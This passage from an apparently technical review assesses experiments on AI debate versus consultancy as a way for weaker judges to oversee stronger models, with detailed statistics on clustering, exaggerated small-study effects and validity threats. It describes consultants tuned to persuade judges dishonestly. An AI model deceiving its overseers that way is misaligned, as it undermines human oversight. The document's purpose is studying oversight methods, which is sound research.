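In the meta-analysis, the gain varied most with whether people or the AI did better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed either alone ($g$ = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding people lowered performance ($g$ = −0.54). In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In Recchia and colleagues' chat study, the figures were 55%, 75% and 71%. Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers also fit the pattern, because they were better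 than the AI on the sentences they judged and improved with its evidence. Bowman and colleagues' participants are the exception. Their assistant was more accurate than they were alone, but with its help they outscored it by about 10 points, perhaps because each could answer questions that the other could not.

Human–AI combinations lost performance on tasks where people chose among fixed options ($g$ = −0.27), as judges do in all the accuracy experiments here. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average, which agrees with the poor results for AI reasoning among Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers.

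The estimated average gain over people alone may be too high. Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that researchers were more likely to publish results in which AI help worked, but did not adjust the estimate for this. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better partner. Their search ended in mid-2023, so their review provides little evidence about the language models of 2026.

### Larger experiments with AI judges

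AI judges cost much less than people, so researchers can test many more questions and conditions. Kenton and colleagues used nine tasks with 128 questions each and four judge models, which took about 5 million model calls. They reported most of the judges' accuracies only in charts, without the exact numbers, so their results are easier to compare with the human results by direction than by size.

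The effects mostly go in the same direction across studies, including debate's advantage over consultancy. On tasks without a hidden text, debate helped GPT-3.5 as a judge (p = 0.037) but gave Gemini Pro 1.0 no significant benefit (p = 0.1). Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, and Gemini Pro 1.5, which was also the debater, both did better with no help. Judges who could read the source text did best. Cutting the exchange from three rounds to one made no significant difference, and a second turn had not helped human judges in the 2022 study either.

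Kenton and colleagues also tested advisers that argued for the answer they would choose themselves. On the hidden-text tasks, the adviser chose the correct answer for 88% of the questions, and consultancy led to higher accuracy than the equivalent debate. The human results also imply that debate would lose its advantage if a large enough majority of consultants were honest.

Arnesen and colleagues come closest to the human figures. Their judge answered 433 hidden-text questions and was right 77% of the time with debate and 68% with an ordinary consultant, a gain of 9 points. Counting each question once gives an interval of about 3 to 15. The size of the gain depended on how strong a form of consultancy they used:

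| Comparison | Accuracy | Gain of debate |
|---|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% | 9 points |
| Two consultants judged separately, with the results averaged | 72% | 5 points |
| Two consultants read together, neither having seen the other's case | 75% | 2 points |

Changing only the consultancy baseline thus moves the gain by 7 points. The agreement with human judges is partly by design, because Arnesen and colleagues had trained the judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, on human verdicts from the two hidden-text studies. Before this training, the model sided with the consultant 72% of the time. This tendency probably explains much of the 22-point gain that Khan and colleagues found with a GPT-4-Turbo judge that lacked this training, although the debaters also differed.

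*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026) tested a different arrangement, in which one model solves a programming or logic problem and defends its solution. In the debate condition, a critic decides whether to agree. The judge can see the whole problem, and nobody has to defend an answer they consider wrong. The paper reports gains in macro-F1, not in points of accuracy. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect". Each F1 score combines the share of those verdicts that are right with the share of solutions deserving that verdict that receive it. A judge who approves everything therefore scores badly even if most solutions are correct.

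| Debater and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy in macro-F1 points | 95% interval (reported) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 6 to 26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 6 to 23 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 11 to 18 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | −1 to 4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | −3 to 3 |

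Debate helped when the critic recognised wrong solutions better than the unaided judge did and the judge checked the critic's claims. No study in the human table has quite this design. The closest is McAleese and colleagues' small test with pairs of programs, where a critic that missed the relevant bugs did not significantly help contractors, which is consistent with the first condition.

Debate's lead in the third row also depended on the judge and its instructions. The lead fell from 14 points to 7 when the researchers gave the Qwen3.5-35B judge simpler instructions, and to 3 when they used a stronger judge with the original instructions. The debate score stayed between 83 and 85 throughout, while the consultancy score rose from 69 to 77 with the simpler instructions and to 81 with the stronger judge. As in the human experiments where judges questioned the consultant themselves, most of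 the change was in how well judges did with consultancy.

The check for variation that gave 3.3 for the five human results gives about 51 for these five pairs of models. About 92% of the variation between the pairs is therefore beyond what sampling error would produce, even though one team ran all the experiments with the same method. The gains from debate may vary just as much among human judges, and the human studies may be too small to detect it.

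## How well the gains are estimated

Most of the confidence intervals given so far treat every judgment as independent. When 21 people answer the same 47 questions, as in Khan and colleagues' experiment, many of the judgments provide partly overlapping evidence, so the correct interval is usually wider. Small studies can also exaggerate a gain because people pay most attention to statistically significant results. Other weaknesses, such as running one condition months after another, could make the estimated gain too high or too low.

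### How repeated judgments widen an interval

Suppose that ten people judge debates about one question. If the story has a passage that settles the matter, nearly all of them will be right, and if the answer rests on a faint hint, many will be wrong. By the tenth judgment, the researchers learn little more about how debate works on other questions. Statisticians call such a group a cluster, and write $\rho$ for the correlation between two judgments in the same cluster. With $m$ judgments per cluster, the variance of the average grows by a factor called the design effect:

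$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

If $\rho$ is 0, each judgment counts as an independent observation. If $\rho$ is 1, the design effect equals $m$, and ten judgments from the same cluster give only as much information as one. The interval widens by a factor equal to the square root of the design effect.

Khan's judges gave about ten verdicts per question on debates and ten on consultancies. The paper does not report $\rho$, which is higher when the questions differ more in difficulty. It equals the variance of the questions' true accuracies divided by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the average accuracy. At 88% accuracy, a $\rho$ of 0.1 means that accuracy varies across questions with a standard deviation of about 10 points. The table shows how the interval around the 9.8-point gain over consultancy changes with $\rho$. The last column accounts for the use of the same questions in both conditions,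 as explained below.

| $\rho$ | Spread between questions in debates | Design effect | 476 debates are worth | Interval, ignoring pairing | Interval with pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1 | 476 | 5 to 15 | 5 to 15 |
| 0.05 | 7 points | 1.5 | 327 | 4 to 16 | 5 to 15 |
| 0.1 | 10 points | 1.9 | 249 | 3 to 16 | 4 to 15 |
| 0.2 | 15 points | 2.8 | 168 | 2 to 18 | 3 to 16 |

Even without pairing, the interval would include zero only if $\rho$ were above about 0.37, which seems unlikely. Six judges' combined votes were right on 95% to 98% of the questions in debates, so there can be very few questions that most of the judges got wrong. Each judge also read a newly generated transcript, which should make judgments of the same question less alike.

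Evaluations of AI models give some idea of how large the effect of clustering can be. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compared standard errors with and without an adjustment for it. The adjustment multiplied them by 1.10 on RACE-H, a reading test with a few questions per passage, by 1.88 on MGSM, a mathematics test with each question in ten languages, and by 3.05 on DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage. If the clusters within each test are about the same size, these factors correspond to a $\rho$ of roughly 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5.

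*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If the same held for Khan's experiment, the interval would run from 2 to 18 points at best and from −2 to 22 at worst. But experiments with human judges have different sources of error, so this is only a rough warning.

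### When pairing narrows the interval again

Debate and consultancy covered the same 47 questions in Khan's experiment. If a question is hard in both conditions, it lowers both accuracies and has little effect on the difference between them. Miller recommends using this whenever two models answer the same questions, because the variance of the difference is then

$$\text{Var}(A-B) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A,B)$$

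and the last term is positive if the two find the same questions hard. For repeated judgments, let $r$ be the correlation between a question's difficulty in debate and its difficulty in consultancy. If the two conditions have similar variances and numbers of judgments, the design effect for the gain becomes approximately

$$1 + (m-1)\rho - m\,r\,\rho$$

The last column of the table uses $r = 0.5$. If $r$ were 1, the factor would be $1-\rho$, and the simple formula would make the interval slightly too wide. With ten judgments per question, the simple formula makes the interval too narrow unless $r$ is at least 0.9. $r$ is probably lower, because a question with one decisive passage is easy to judge in a debate, where the opponent can quote the passage, but hard with a dishonest consultant who leaves it out.

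Pairing cannot reduce the uncertainty where the conditions used different questions. Khan's judges answered 24 other questions without help, with 20 judgments of each. Treating all judgments as independent gives an interval of 23 to 33 points for debate's 28-point gain over no help. The interval widens to 20 to 37 points if $\rho$ is 0.1 and to 17 to 39 if $\rho$ is 0.2. The gain is still large, but its size is much less certain than one would expect from 956 judgments.

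Adding judges makes the estimated gains more precise only up to a point. Miller shows that repeated answers to the same question reduce the noise in the answers but not the uncertainty from sampling the questions. With 47 questions, a $\rho$ of 0.1 and an $r$ of 0.5, the margin around the gain over consultancy could never fall below about 3.4 points, however many people judged. Narrowing it further would require more stories.

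### Judges and questions at the same time

The same people also judge repeatedly, about 23 debates each in Khan's experiment. Judges and questions are crossed, which means that every judgment belongs to one judge's cluster and one question's cluster. Both kinds of repetition then add to the variance:

$$1 + (m_q-1)\rho_q + (m_j-1)\rho_j$$

The subscript $q$ is for questions and $j$ for judges. With $\rho_q = 0.1$ and $\rho_j = 0.05$, the design effect is 3.0 and the interval for the gain over consultancy is 2 to 18 points. But judges also took part in both conditions. If the correlation between conditions is 0.5 for both judges and questions, the interval narrows to 3–16 points.

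The usual remedy is a mixed-effects model with terms for both judges and questions. Michael and colleagues included only judges in theirs. To include questions, they would need two more terms, $v_{\text{question}}$ for a question's overall difficulty and $v_{\text{question, condition}}$ for any unusual difficulty in one condition. Another method is to draw whole questions and whole judges at random many times, recalculate the gain each time, and see how much it varies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* resamples whole questions in this way because its paraphrases of one question are not independent.

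Clustering matters most for results that only just reached significance. The 2023 study had only about 1.5 human debates per question, but its judges averaged eight debates each. Its interval already began at about zero, and a design effect of 1.2 would widen it to run from −1 to 22 points. Khan's interactive comparison has a published p-value of 0.048. If that value treats judgments as independent, a $\rho$ of 0.05 between judgments of the same question would raise it to about 0.07 in an unpaired comparison. The static comparison's p-value would rise only from 0.001 to 0.003.

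### Why significant results from small studies tend to be too large

In the 2023 study, the gain from human debate over human consultancy had a standard error of about 5.3 points. An estimated gain is significant at the usual level only if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here is 10.4 points. If the true gain were 5 points, only about 15% of studies this size would find a significant benefit. Those studies would all estimate the gain at 10.4 points or more, over twice its true size, and their estimates would average 13 points.

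Gelman and Carlin's *Beyond Power Calculations* (2014) calls this kind of overestimate a Type M (magnitude) error, and a significant result in the wrong direction a Type S (sign) error. It recommends calculating how likely each error is for a given design. The table shows these probabilities for a standard error of 5.3 points.

| True gain | Chance of a significant gain | Average significant gain | Exaggeration | Significant results with the wrong sign |
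|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 6% | 12.6 points | 6.3 times | 15% |
| 5 points | 15% | 13.1 points | 2.6 times | 1% |
| 10 points | 47% | 14.5 points | 1.4 times | almost none |
| 15 points | 81% | 16.8 points | 1.1 times | almost none |

The row that applies depends on the true gain, which is unknown. Gelman and Carlin regard finding a plausible value from outside the study as the hardest part of the calculation. Using the study's own estimate would be circular, since that is the number in doubt. Later experiments suggest a true gain of around 10 points, which would make the exaggeration modest, but those experiments had different debaters and judges.

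How much the measured gain is likely to exaggerate the true gain also depends on whether the result would have been published if it weren't significant. The measured gain of 10.5 points is barely above the threshold for significance. If researchers published every result, this one would be about 1.7 times as likely with a true gain of 10 as with a true gain of 5. If they published only significant gains, it would be about 1.8 times as likely with a true gain of 5, because a true gain of 10 would usually produce a larger significant estimate. The first case is probably closer to the truth, since some of these researchers had published null results before.

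Khan's experiment is much less exposed to this problem. The standard error of the difference in accuracy between all debates and all consultancies was 2.4 points, before any adjustment for clustering. If the true gain were 5 points, just over half of such experiments would find a significant gain, and their estimates would average about 7 points.

Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin*, recommends Type S and M error calculations to others but would not typically use them himself, because he does not want to summarise evidence by its statistical significance. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, was surprised by this, since the 2014 article recommends the calculations both before and after collecting data. For the debate studies, the calculations are mainly useful as a warning against taking 10.5 points from one small experiment as the likely size of the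 benefit.

### Other threats and the direction in which they push

The remaining threats come from how the researchers ran the experiments. In the table, "up" means the measured gain is probably larger than the true gain, and "down" means it is probably smaller.

| Threat | Studies affected | Likely direction |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers changed the procedure during data collection | Michael and colleagues (added consultancy in the fifth month); Parrish and colleagues, two-turn study (changed the bonuses); Recchia and colleagues, web research (changed the pay and time rules) | Unknown |
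| Conditions ran at different times or as separate surveys | Michael and colleagues; Khan and colleagues (no-help condition only); the COVID-19 study; Carro and colleagues; Jain and colleagues; Bowman and colleagues | Up for the COVID-19 and fact-checking studies, down for Bowman and colleagues, otherwise unknown |
| Researchers selected judges by performance or agreement | Khan and colleagues; Parrish and colleagues, two-turn study; the COVID-19 study; Bowman and colleagues | Up for the last two, probably down for the two-turn study, unknown for Khan's |
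| Authors judged | Michael and colleagues; Saunders and colleagues (validity of criticisms) | Probably up for the first, unknown for the second |
| Several comparisons without correction | Michael and colleagues; Khan and colleagues; the COVID-19 study; Jain and colleagues | Up for any result singled out because it was significant |
| Errors in the answer key | All the studies using QuALITY; possibly Carro and colleagues | Down |
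| No mention of preregistration | Michael and colleagues; Khan and colleagues; Parrish and colleagues, two-turn study | Up, if it had any effect |

The order of conditions is the biggest concern when judges practise in one condition before starting another. The COVID-19 judges had already practised on consultancies when they began the debates, and the order in the 2022 chat experiment favoured the unaided condition. Khan's main comparison avoids this problem because judges received debates and consultancies in a mixed order and did not see the correct answers after training.

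When the same judges serve in both conditions, selecting them changes the group that the result describes but does not bias the comparison. For the two-turn study, Parrish and colleagues picked judges who were good at finding answers in a text by themselves, which left arguments less room to improve their accuracy. In the COVID-19 study, selection applied only to the debates, so it could have created part of the measured gain.

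Khan and colleagues revised their prompts, models and word limits over seven pilot rounds, but used new questions in each round and in the main test, so they could not have tuned the debates to the main test's 47 questions. They did tune the consultants to be persuasive, which made dishonest ones harder to catch and probably increased debate's lead over consultancy. That is reasonable if the aim is to imitate a capable deceiver. In one pilot, they gave consultants twice the debaters' word limit to check whether debate led only because judges received more text, and judges were still more accurate with debate.

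The interactive result in that experiment has a p-value of 0.048. Doubling it, the simplest correction for making two comparisons, gives 0.096, which is not significant at the 0.05 level. The static result would remain significant at 0.002.

Errors in the answer key make gains look smaller. Suppose that the official answer is wrong for a share $e$ of the questions, and that judges do equally well at finding the truth on these questions. A judge who finds the truth on one of them then counts as mistaken, and one who misses it counts as correct, so

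$$\text{measured gain} = (1-2e) \times \text{true gain}$$

The debaters in Michael and colleagues' 2023 study considered 10% of the official answers entirely debatable and another 3% more likely wrong than right. If half of the debatable answers were wrong, $e$ would be about 8%, and a measured gain of 10.5 points would correspond to a true gain of about 12. This correction is probably too large, because Michael and colleagues told judges to look for the answer the question writer had marked correct, even if they disagreed with it. Khan and colleagues' data should contain fewer such errors, since they also required every untimed reader to have called the question unambiguous, and they checked each question by hand.

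Preregistration means publishing the planned analysis before collecting data, so that nobody can choose it to suit the results. The 2023 paper restricts its results to questions that need more than a sentence or two of context. This rule is sensible, but a preregistered plan would have shown that the researchers chose it before seeing how the judges did. It would also have shown whether human debate against human consultancy was always the main comparison. Khan and colleagues had less freedom to choose a comparison that suited the results, because debate had already beaten consultancy in every pilot that included both. The null result of the two-turn study is less concerning, since researchers who adjust their analysis usually do so to find an effect.

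### What supports the estimates

Several groups have found gains of about 10 points over consultancy with different debaters, judges and questions. The two hidden-text teams were not entirely separate, since they shared an author and thanked each other's members for advice. The COVID-19 study and the experiment by Carro and colleagues used real-world facts instead of stories from QuALITY, so problems specific to that dataset cannot explain their results.

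Clustering is also unlikely to explain the overall pattern. If it doubled the variance of every study, the interval around the 9-point average of the five human results would run from 4 to 14 points instead of 6 to 12. This adjustment accounts only for random error and would not remove a bias shared by the studies, such as practice or selection favouring debate in several of them.

Some of the results also held after further checks, such as adjusting for differences between judges in the 2023 study. When Khan and colleagues combined the main test with the seven pilots (3,315 judgments in total), they got similar results to the main test alone. The pilots had used different prompts and amounts of optimisation, so the advantage does not seem to depend on the final setup. However, the pilots used the same pool of judges as the main test.

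### Released data and reanalyses

Other researchers can check the results using the released data. Recchia and colleagues' reanalysis of the 2022 chat experiment changed the interpretation of the gain but not its size.

Khan and colleagues used the 2023 human debates to train a GPT-3.5 judge on 569 examples and a GPT-3.5 debater on 1,063 arguments by winning debaters. Training the judge on the correct answers improved its accuracy, but training it to imitate the human judges' reasoning made it worse. Neither experiment re-estimated how much debate had helped people.

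Reanalysing the 2023 sessions could answer several of the open questions about that study. The reanalysis could add question terms to the mixed-effects model and exclude author-judged sessions from both debate and consultancy. It could also compare only the sessions from June onwards, when both conditions were running, although this would discard many of the debates. But reanalysis cannot add to the 96 consultancies in the dataset, and that sample size alone leaves a margin of error of about 9 points either way on their average accuracy.
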